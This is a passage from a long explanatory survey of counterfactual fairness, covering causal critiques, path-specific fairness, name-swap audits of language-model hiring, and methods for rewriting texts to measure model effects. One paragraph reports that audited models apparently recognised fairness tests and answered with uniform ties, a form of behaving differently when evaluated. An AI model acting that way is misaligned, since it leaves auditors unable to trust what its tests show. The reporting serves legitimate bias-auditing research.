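A weaker criterion would require only that the average prediction be the same if everyone belonged to either group. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a model could meet it while treating half of the people much worse and the other half much better on account of their race. They prefer to state their equations openly as provisional conjectures. Where several sets of equations are plausible, they suggest looking for a predictor that is approximately fair under all of them. Silva favours calculating a range of possible answers. Either approach shows the uncertainty, but if the range is wide, an auditor may be unable to decide whether the model is fair.

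A different problem arises when the data leave people out. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, imagine a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study each day. Few people with this disability get as far as applying, so those who do are exceptional. A method that compares her with other disabled applicants would class her as average and then treat her like an average applicant without the disability.

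Silva replies that the definition doesn't require this. Suppose the equations include the assumption that nobody would score lower without the disability. Then a disabled applicant would, without the disability, score at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. A predictor that increases with both actual and counterfactual scores will therefore rank her at least as high as the other applicant. This defence works only if the modeller already suspects that the data are selective. The Level 3 method of subtracting what is typical for a group would still give the wrong result.

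### Whether race can vary on its own

The calculation also assumes that "had her race been different" has a clear meaning. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have argued that it doesn't. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, summarise the argument as follows. A causal model needs *modularity*, which means that changing one variable doesn't by definition change the others. But race consists partly of social norms about names, schools, jobs and much else. If we try to imagine a Black applicant as white while keeping the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, the name and the degree no longer mean the same thing to other people. Race and these features are therefore not separate variables connected only by cause and effect.

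Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by considering three views of what race is. If races are biological kinds, one could imagine changing a person's race alone, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If societies created races through history and the exercise of power, race can't be detached from that history and varied in one individual. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the first view.

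Kusner and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experiments that swap names on job applications change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because claims that unfairness is real rely on causal chains that start from race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of the perception of race either, and that the defence mainly serves the modeller's convenience. In response to such criticism, Silva argues that even if no single intervention could control every aspect of race, some aspects could still be causes.

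Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the causal claim and the social account of race. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, although nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its exact shade. In the same way, race can be a cause at a higher level of description, and one changes it by changing some of the lower-level features that make it up. Modularity then fails between race and its constituents, as one would expect, but this does not rule out a causal model. Somebody still has to decide which lower-level features belong to race, and Mossé and colleagues say that this is partly a moral judgment.

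That decision would affect the insurer's answer. If growing up in the other group means only a different taste in cars, our driver's aggressiveness stays at 1. If it also means a different neighbourhood with different driving habits, her aggressiveness might change too, and 2(X − A) would then no longer be counterfactually fair. The attribute flip avoids this difficulty because a clerk can change the race field without deciding what race is, but for the same reason we learn little about race from the result.

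*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using *backtracking* counterfactuals, which keep all the equations and change the background factors to values that would have led to a different A.

### Effects that may be fair

Even when the counterfactual has a clear meaning and the equations are right, it may be wrong to remove every effect of a protected attribute. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, gives the example of a transport department that predicts accident rates from driving ability before it issues licences. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and so a protected attribute, but it also reduces driving ability. The prediction would have been different without the impairment, so it violates counterfactual fairness, yet refusing the licence seems fair.

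Beigang proposes that an attribute may affect the prediction only as much as it really affects the outcome. If the impairment raises a person's accident risk by 8 percentage points, the prediction may rise by up to 8 points. This gives a sensible answer about licences. But because the rule limits only the size of the effect, regardless of whether it arose unfairly, it would also allow a bank to pass on the effects of employers' prejudice. If that prejudice raises a group's risk of default by 5 points, the bank's prediction may also rise by 5 points.

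Silva concedes that the bank has a point, since an applicant who can't find work because of prejudice may really default, and a loan that leaves her in debt may not help her. He suggests that governments or charities could cover some of the losses on such loans, so that the applicant doesn't bear the whole risk of other people's prejudice. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) raises the same worry about child protection, where a decision to investigate should depend on a child's actual risk of neglect, not on what it would have been if the child had been of a different race all along.

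*Path-specific fairness* deals with these cases by removing only the effects that somebody judges unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate it with college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities E, which affect an applicant's preparation M and her test score T. The score also depends on preparation. A college might accept the effect of race through preparation but object to its effect on the test score through, say, access to test coaching.

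Consider the invented equations M := 10E and T := 5E + M. An applicant with E = 4 has M = 40 and T = 60. If her race had been different, E would have been 6. A full counterfactual changes her preparation to 60 and her score to 30 + 60 = 90. To follow only the coaching path, we use the new value of E in the first term of the score but keep her actual preparation, which gives a score of 30 + 40 = 70.

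| Effects of race judged unfair | Race entered | Score entered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direct use of race | other | 60 |
| Only the coaching path | actual | 70 |
| All | other | 90 |

In each case the decision is fair if the chance of admission is the same as for her actual race and a score of 60. The first row is the attribute flip, which therefore amounts to a path-specific test for someone who thinks that only the direct use of race is unfair. The third row is counterfactual fairness. The choice between them is a moral one that admissions data can't settle. In the driving licence example, one could declare the path through driving ability fair. Similarly, Kusner and colleagues describe how a university that regards applicants' choice of course as free could use it even though gender affects it.

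### Admission by lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what would happen to applicants if a college obeyed these criteria. They simulated 100,000 applicants, one group of whom had fewer educational opportunities, and looked for the policies that would produce the most graduates while giving some weight to diversity. For each criterion they examined, another policy admitted more members of the disadvantaged group and also produced more graduates. They also proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, the same is true of any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or its path-specific versions. Everyone who values graduation and doesn't dislike diversity would prefer a different policy, including people who care most about the disadvantaged group.

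When the college knew only race and test scores, counterfactual fairness even required it to admit applicants by lottery. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have an 80% chance. If such an applicant's race had been different, she might have had any score, and her average chance over all those scores must still be 80%. Nobody's chance is above 80%, so everyone in the other group must have exactly that chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in her own group has it too. The college must therefore give everyone the same chance whatever their score, and can only adjust that chance to fit the number of places. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, it could select by age but still not by score.

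The argument fails if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, because the college could then set cut-offs that differ by that amount. The insurance example avoids a lottery for the same reason, since X := A + U shifts every driver's preference by exactly 1. The solution to the red car therefore depends on a constant shift, which Nilforoshan and colleagues consider unrealistic for test scores because race probably affects different people's scores differently.

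Silva responds to such results by arguing that counterfactual fairness was meant to filter the information that goes into a prediction, not to allocate places. A college could rank applicants by a fair prediction of their grades and then pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from a disadvantaged group. But the final decision, which is what an applicant would complain about, may then depend on race in a way that the prediction doesn't. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect an admission might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to avoid it, and the theorems establish that loss without showing that it is too great.

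### The dispute over demographic parity

A far simpler criterion, *demographic parity*, requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so an auditor can check it without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly equivalent, which would make the causal equations unnecessary.

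They prove that counterfactually fair predictions satisfy demographic parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. If the factors aren't independent of it, counterfactually fair predictions can violate demographic parity. Suppose, for example, that members of one group are more often born in a region with dangerous roads, and that the insurer uses birthplace. A driver's race doesn't cause her birthplace, so changing her race wouldn't change the prediction, but the two groups would get different predictions on average. Silva adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection with demographic parity either.

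In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the person's background factor. A second predictor then returns that factor unchanged. Changing the person's race while keeping the factor fixed therefore leaves the second prediction the same.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it one. The example with two levels of aggressiveness supports him. The predictions of 2(X − A) have the same distribution in both groups whether U₀ and U₁ are always equal or completely unrelated, but the model is counterfactually fair only if they are equal. Rosenblatt and Witter do say they may build a causal model of their choice, so they have shown that every predictor with demographic parity is fair under some causal model. Silva wants to know whether it is fair under the true one. Their construction is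 still a useful warning to auditors, because a company that may choose its own causal model can get any such predictor declared fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law-school study and added two simple methods, which adjust each student's predicted grade according to her position within her own group. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, lower than Level 2's 0.936 but higher than Level 3's 0.908. The simple methods preserve an ordinary predictor's ranking within each group. Levels 2 and 3 drastically changed that ranking for 40 randomly chosen Black men, which Rosenblatt and Witter count against the causal methods. Silva answers that grades are so noisy in these data that even an ordinary predictor ranks students very differently from how their actual grades rank them.

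Their results for Level 3 are more troubling for the causal approach. Level 3 assumes that the personal remainders are independent of race and sex, which can be tested, unlike most of what the equations imply. In the repeated study, the remainders for the entrance exam differed between groups far more than chance would explain (P ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), and the resulting predictions violated demographic parity. Level 3 was perfectly fair to every student according to its own equations, which did not fit the data.

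## The same résumé under another name: what an attribute flip measures

An attribute flip doesn't require the causal equations that make counterfactual fairness hard to check. Economists used attribute flips to test employers long before anyone used them to test software. In a *correspondence study*, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in a sign of race or sex, and count the replies.

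The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés, for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. One of each, chosen at random, had a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the others had names like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers picked first names that were much more common among either Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which was distinctively Black in the records but didn't sound Black to many people.

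Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.7 if we treat the résumés as independent. An applicant gained as much from a white-sounding name as from eight more years of experience. Later studies found smaller gaps. For example, *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reports a gap of 2.6 points in a later experiment whose fictitious applicants were more educated. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews how researchers have since applied the method to software.

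### What the swapped name changes

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the 3.2-point difference is an effect of the names. They note that, strictly speaking, their results concern the "racial soundingness of names". They changed the name the employer read but not the schools and jobs on the résumé, just as a clerk can edit one field of a loan application without changing the others.

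A world counterfactual would also change the applicant's record. Suppose a Black applicant has three years less experience than she would have had if earlier employers had treated her as they treated white applicants. According to Bertrand and Mullainathan, a year of experience adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a callback. The table shows how much her chance would rise with a new employer that reads names and with one that deletes them first.

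| New employer | Only the name changes | Earlier and present employers treat her as white |
|---|---|---|
| Reads names | 3.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Deletes names | 0 | 1.2 points |

The employer who deletes names passes the attribute flip perfectly, but she still has a lower chance because of what earlier employers did.

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that researchers can also study the present employer without holding everything else fixed. Let y(z, v) be the employer's response to an applicant of race z with other features v. The *all-else-equal effect* is the average of y(1, v) − y(0, v), with the same mix of features for both races. The *within-race effect* is the average of y(1, v) over the features typical of race 1, minus the average of y(0, v) over those typical of race 0. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic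 voters preferred Hispanic candidates by the within-race measure but showed no detectable preference by the all-else-equal measure.

Leavitt regards the choice between the two as a claim about what race is. On the social account of race that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu defend, keeping the other features equal leaves out part of race's effect. But an employer who never sees a name and rewards experience would also show a within-race effect if one group has less experience. Someone who thinks employers are entitled to reward experience would call that a difference in qualifications. Even this effect is a comparison of two applicants as they are now, so we can't learn from it what one applicant's record would have been had their race been different.

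### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé twice under different names without risking discovery, so their study shows only averages. A language model can process the same résumé under both names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with fourteen models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview.

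The table shows five of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white names, and the last two columns give the number of pairs in which it accepted only one of the two applicants.

| Model | Released | Accepted | Gap in points (95% interval) | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 |
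| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 |

Of the thirteen models released after 2023, seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so only without a correction for the number of tests, and four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women.

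Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation. It also accepted nine out of ten applicants, which makes it a poor stand-in for employers who call back one in twelve. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the gap changed direction because of the later training developers use to make models behave acceptably. Age can't be the only factor, because a larger Llama model released four months after the one in the table had a gap of just −0.16. Other audits also disagree on the direction. According to *Can AI Judge You?*, a large experiment from 2025 found lower scores for Black men's names, and a study of Indian interview transcripts found no significant effect of names that signal caste, gender or region.

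An average gap near zero can also hide many individual differences. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, the name would have decided the result in each of those pairs. Gao and colleagues assume it does, because they used the setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer. But Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research in which models changed their answers on re-runs even at such settings. They recommend measuring how often this happens, the *noise floor*, before attributing a changed answer to a name. Without that measurement, we can't tell how many of the 1,775 differences come from the names. The average gap is more reliable evidence, since random changes should affect both names about equally.

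### The same facts in different words

Employers may also use a model to summarise résumés for someone else to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated 982,656 such summaries with four models. They gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), and ran every version twice to measure how much the summaries varied when the name stayed the same. The first three sentences of each summary had to describe the applicant's experience, and the fourth had to assess how well that experience suited the job.

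The descriptions of experience stayed largely the same whatever the name, and the average tone differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the fourth sentence, most differences were also small, but a few were large. One model's summary for a chief executive's job listed "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's, which sounds more like something he had already done. Changing the name produced such large differences more often than re-running with the same name in three of the four models, and about equally often in GPT-4o-mini.

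To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers asked two models to score applicants from 1 to 10. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 6. If three of an applicant's eight versions reach 6, 3 × 5 = 15 of the 28 pairs of names lead to different decisions. The table gives the average share of such pairs when a model called Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judging model reads | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
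|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group averages no longer differed, but individual scores varied more with the name. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability*. A company that compares only group averages would miss it, even though an applicant might lose an interview because of it.

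Still, the name is often not the underlying cause. Of the cases in which swapping names changed the fourth sentence a lot, between 72% and 88% also changed a lot when the researchers re-ran the model with the same name. An employer could therefore find most of the unreliable summaries by running the model twice on each application, without knowing applicants' race, and have a person review those applications. The experiment didn't include human recruiters, so we don't know how much the wording would influence them.

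Nghiem and colleagues also say that a score violates counterfactual fairness if it changes with the name. That doesn't follow, as the insurer's second model in the red-car example shows.

### How the question affects the answer

The same model can seem to favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that they were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered her less pay.

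*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tests whether the format of the question explains why audits disagree. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but placed some of them lower when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

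None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than white names, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. A larger follow-up made it unlikely that hiring rankings contain a penalty as big as the one reported for charitable aid, but the samples for lending and triage were too small to rule out one that large.

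The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of a demographic group was 0.049. The paper's title overstates this result, because the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

Position can have a much larger effect if the model has to pick a winner. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared versions of the same résumé that signalled different ethnic backgrounds. When they didn't allow ties, models overwhelmingly chose the candidate listed first, and minority versions appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo-Australian ones. This apparently severe discrimination disappeared when they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

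Ties can mislead too, if a model detects the test and answers accordingly. Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks every time four candidates had the same application under names from four ethnic groups, but also every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When later asked what such requests had been for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications varied in quality. Identical applications and recognisable tests always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which led to the ties. It does show that a tie between identical applications is weak evidence about how a model would rank real applicants, whose applications always differ.

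Even careful auditors can accidentally change more than the name. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the racial gap seemed to reverse. They then noticed that the Black and white names in this part of the study were attached to different applications. Once they compared the same applications, a difference of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01.

### Different signals of the same group

The result also depends on how the auditor signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals: a first name, a dialect, a history of earlier conversations and an explicit statement. The study used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary or legal advice, not for hiring decisions. None of the correct answers depended on the user's race.

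In eight of the nine combinations of model and kind of advice, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor who relied on one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases. Changing the signal also affected the models' answers more than changing the race. Across prompts, the changes caused by Black and white versions of the same signal had an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different signals of the same race.

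One reason is that a model may rarely infer race from some signals. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99% of the prompts that said so, but in only 9% to 36% of those with a distinctively Black name, depending on the list of names. When the signal was the user's earlier conversations, the rate was below 2%. A small gap in results between names can therefore mean that a model treats the groups alike or that it doesn't associate the names with them. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly worried that employers might not notice a name.

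Signals of an attribute also carry other information. OLMo-2, one of the three models, never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It must have responded to the vocabulary or grammar without classifying the user by race.

Names can suggest a social class, a region or, because fashions change, an age. Bertrand and Mullainathan's names came from babies born in one state between 1974 and 1979. To check whether employers were reacting to class, they compared callback rates with the average education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship. This makes it less likely that employers were reacting to class alone, but it doesn't rule out other associations, and a language model may have learned different ones from its training text. Using several names for each group, as Young and Matthews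 recommend, prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it doesn't remove an association that all the names share.

Whether an auditor should try to remove such associations depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. Someone who wants to know whether an employer objects to race itself has to separate race from class. But if the employer rejects Lakisha because her name makes him think of poverty, an applicant with that name still loses the interview. Leavitt argues that such linked perceptions may be part of the effect of race rather than a flaw in the experiment.

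### What an employer or a court can learn

According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment* (treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race) from *disparate impact* (using a rule that disadvantages a group, even if the rule never mentions that group).

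A name swap is most useful as evidence of disparate treatment. If a model accepts a résumé under one name and repeatedly rejects it under another, the applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference. A test meant to show how a particular employer screens applicants should use that employer's own model, instructions and question format. Proving that the employer broke the law may require more, such as evidence that someone acted on the model's answers.

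A company that finds a gap might delete names before the model reads the résumés. Chen and Xiao tested how much information about ethnic background would remain. They wrote 620 résumés that had no names, had the same entry for languages, and differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. Nine models could choose one of five backgrounds or answer that the background was unclear. On average, they identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. The rate was 100% for explicit clues and between 9% and 69% for subtle ones.

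A model that can infer an applicant's background doesn't necessarily use it. When the models scored the same résumés for suitability, minority and Anglo-Australian versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted every applicant, so their yes-or-no decisions couldn't have revealed a preference. A name swap would miss the influence of other clues to ethnicity in the résumé, because they stay the same under both names. For example, a model that marks down everyone who volunteers at a Vietnamese community centre would do so whether the applicant is called Nguyen or Baker.

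A name swap also can't detect disparate impact from unequal qualifications. If a model rejects applicants with gaps in their employment, and Black applicants have more gaps because employers hire them less readily, a résumé with a gap will fail under either name. The company has to compare what share of real applicants from each group pass the screening to find the disadvantage. To justify the rule, it also needs evidence that people with gaps do the job less well, which a name swap can't provide.

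## A restaurant review rewritten: changing one thing in a text

An auditor can change the name on a résumé by replacing a word or two, but many features of a text don't correspond to a particular word. Suppose a model predicts how many stars a diner gave a restaurant from the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To find out how much the good food raised the prediction, someone has to rewrite the review.

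An editor could write "terrible lobster" and leave the rest of the review alone, much as a clerk changes one field on a form. We could also ask what this diner would have written if the lobster had really been terrible. She might have complained and got on even worse with the waiter, or not bothered to mention the decor. The edited review gives a model counterfactual, while the review she would have written gives a world counterfactual about the prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both are complete new texts, whereas on an application form one can see which fields changed.

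### Fifteen thousand restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a collection of edited reviews to test methods that explain a model's predictions by concepts such as food quality. They took 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking website, and paid people to edit them. Each edit had to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor had aimed for.

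The researchers also trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average effect of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the model responds 45% more strongly to service than readers do.

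To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compared the change it predicted for each edit with the actual change in the model's output. The average distance between the two is the method's error. A very simple method did best overall. It finds another real review with the aspects the edited review should have, such as bad food, good decor and rude service, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. Only two of the more elaborate methods came top or joint top on any of the three distance measures.

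*CEBaB* describes its edits both as the reviews that people would have written if one aspect of the meal had been different and all else the same, and as edits that keep all other properties of the text constant. An editor who has only the text can try to keep its other properties constant, but has to guess what the reviewer would have written. The edits have since served as a standard for machine editors. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had a language model change one concept and keep the confounding concepts fixed, and the model's edits predicted the measured effects better than matching with other reviews did.

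### Side effects of a rewrite

Editors can also change things by accident. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. They added typing errors to film reviews that start with a vowel, then tried to measure how much starting with a vowel affects the score. The true effect should be about zero. But when GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points.

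Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to a vowel. The errors stay corrected, the score stays at −5.6, and the difference in score between the two rewrites is zero. Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect. It could fail if, for instance, a language model writes more when it makes a review negative than when it makes one positive.

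With real reward models, length appeared to raise scores much more in a plain comparison of long and short answers than in the double rewrite. Much of the apparent effect in the plain comparison may therefore come from other differences between the answers.

Rewriting twice removes accidental changes, but somebody still has to decide which changes are accidental. Corrected typing errors are accidental if the rewrite was meant to change only the first letter of a review. But when a rewrite turns the lobster from good to bad, the diner's harsher words about the waiter might be a consequence of the bad lobster.

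### Isolated and natural effects

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) precisely defines changing one thing in a text. The paper studies how language affects readers, but its definition also applies to a model that reads the text. The *isolated effect* of an attribute, such as praise for the food, compares texts with and without the attribute, keeping the mix of remaining language the same in both groups. It is the counterpart of Leavitt's all-else-equal effect. The *natural effect*, like the within-race effect, compares texts with and without the attribute as they usually occur, so the remaining language differs too.

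Suppose readers rate a review at 1.5 stars, plus 1.8 if it praises the food and 1 if it praises the service. Of the reviews that praise the food, 80% also praise the service, compared with 30% of the others. The isolated effect of praising the food is 1.8 stars. The natural effect is 1.8 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 1 = 2.3 stars.

We can't necessarily learn from either number what would have happened if the food had been bad and the diner had written her own review. If good restaurants hire both good cooks and good waiters, one bad lobster wouldn't have changed the service, and the answer is 1.8. If bad food makes diners find fault with the waiter, the answer is 2.3. The natural effect is 2.3 in either case, because it is calculated the same way for confounders and downstream features.

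Lin and colleagues estimate isolated effects from existing texts, without rewriting any. A program summarises the remaining language, and a statistical adjustment makes the texts with and without the attribute comparable. A crude summary may leave out something that affects readers. A very detailed one may almost reveal whether the attribute is present, which leaves few comparable texts. They show that the resulting error is at most

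σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

Here σ measures how badly the summary predicts readers' responses, and ν increases when comparable texts are scarce. The researcher has to choose C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted language could matter.

In a test on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, the estimates approached the known effects as the summary grew from two categories of words to nine. A test with real outcomes was less informative. It compared estimates from Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs with the result of a clinical trial. The 95% interval contained both the trial's result and zero, whichever summary the researchers used. The trial also measured how the drugs affect patients, not how mentioning them affects readers, so the text in this test was only a record of real features.

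### Interviews written from known equations

To find out what an author would have written, one needs equations for the facts and for the writing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such ideal counterfactual texts intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, get around the problem by inventing the equations and having a language model do all the writing. They created three data sets: interviews in which personnel staff ask working nurses about themselves and their jobs, descriptions of symptoms on a medical forum, and personal statements by job applicants. An interview and its counterfactual arise as follows:

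1. A program draws the nurse's gender, age, race, department and other features from the equations and stores the random noise.
2. It picks a persona, which consists of three facts about the nurse, and a template for the conversation.
3. GPT-4o writes the interview from all this, with its randomness switched off.
4. The program changes one feature, recalculates the downstream features with the stored noise, and has GPT-4o write a new interview with the same persona and template.

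One interview is with James, an African American man who works in psychiatry. The equation for the department is

department := 0.5 × G + 0.4 × R + 0.4 + noise, rounded,

where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is 0 for African Americans, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. A noise term of 0.8 would fit James, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. For a woman with the same noise the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, and the nurse in the counterfactual interview does work in intensive care. An editor told to change only the gender would have left her in psychiatry.

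The data sets are for testing models that predict, among other things, whether a nurse will experience violence at work. In the equation for violence, gender and department each count 0.5 per unit. The full change lowers the nurse's risk score by 1 before rounding, while changing gender alone would lower it by 0.5. The benchmark measures how a model's predictions differ between texts. The equations only have to determine which texts to compare, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that they describe how hospitals work.

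They tested explanation methods on five models, and the table shows three of those methods. An error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar texts, as judged by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Find texts with the same other features | 0.45 | 69% |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |

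On *CEBaB*, editing by a language model had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well there because human editors wrote the correct answers, and a language model can imitate human edits. On their own benchmark, a method scores well by following the equations, which the editing model has never seen. Matching has an advantage because the texts it searches come from those equations. The editing model, Gemini, also differs from the model that wrote the originals, so differences in style could have added to its error.

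The comparison may be slightly unfair to editing for another reason. Toker and colleagues chose an instruction that keeps confounders fixed and lets mediators change, and they report that it worked best. But in their results, an instruction to keep everything else fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and 58% correct orderings instead of 54%. The difference is too small to change the overall ranking. Perhaps letting mediators change helps only an editor who knows how they would change.

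The researchers also measured how strongly the models responded to demographic features, and they report that GPT-4o responded only weakly, probably because of its later training. This holds for the personal statements, where changing the applicant's gender moved its predictions by 0.21, compared with a true effect of 0.37. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any of the other four models. In the personal statements, gender affects an applicant's quality only through features such as education and work experience, so the 0.21 includes the model's response to changes in those features. Swapping only the names would leave that response out.

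### Keeping the random draws

Toker and colleagues had to switch off GPT-4o's randomness because a language model normally picks each word by a random draw. With new draws, the second interview could have contained a completely different story, and the difference in predictions would have reflected much more than gender. Removing the randomness made the texts repetitive, so they added personas and templates.

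*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the model choose words at random and reuses the random numbers behind those choices. A language model scores every possible next word, and a higher score means a higher probability. To pick a word, one can add an independent random number to each score and take the word with the largest sum. If the random numbers follow a particular skewed bell curve, the *Gumbel distribution*, this picks each word with exactly the probability the model gives it. The random numbers are then the background factors, and everything else is deterministic.

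Suppose a model continues "The lobster was" with "fine" (60%) or "dull" (40%), and changing the prompt makes the probabilities 30% and 70%. If we use the logarithms of the probabilities as scores, "fine" and "dull" score −0.51 and −0.92 before the change, and −1.20 and −0.36 after it. Here are two possible draws.

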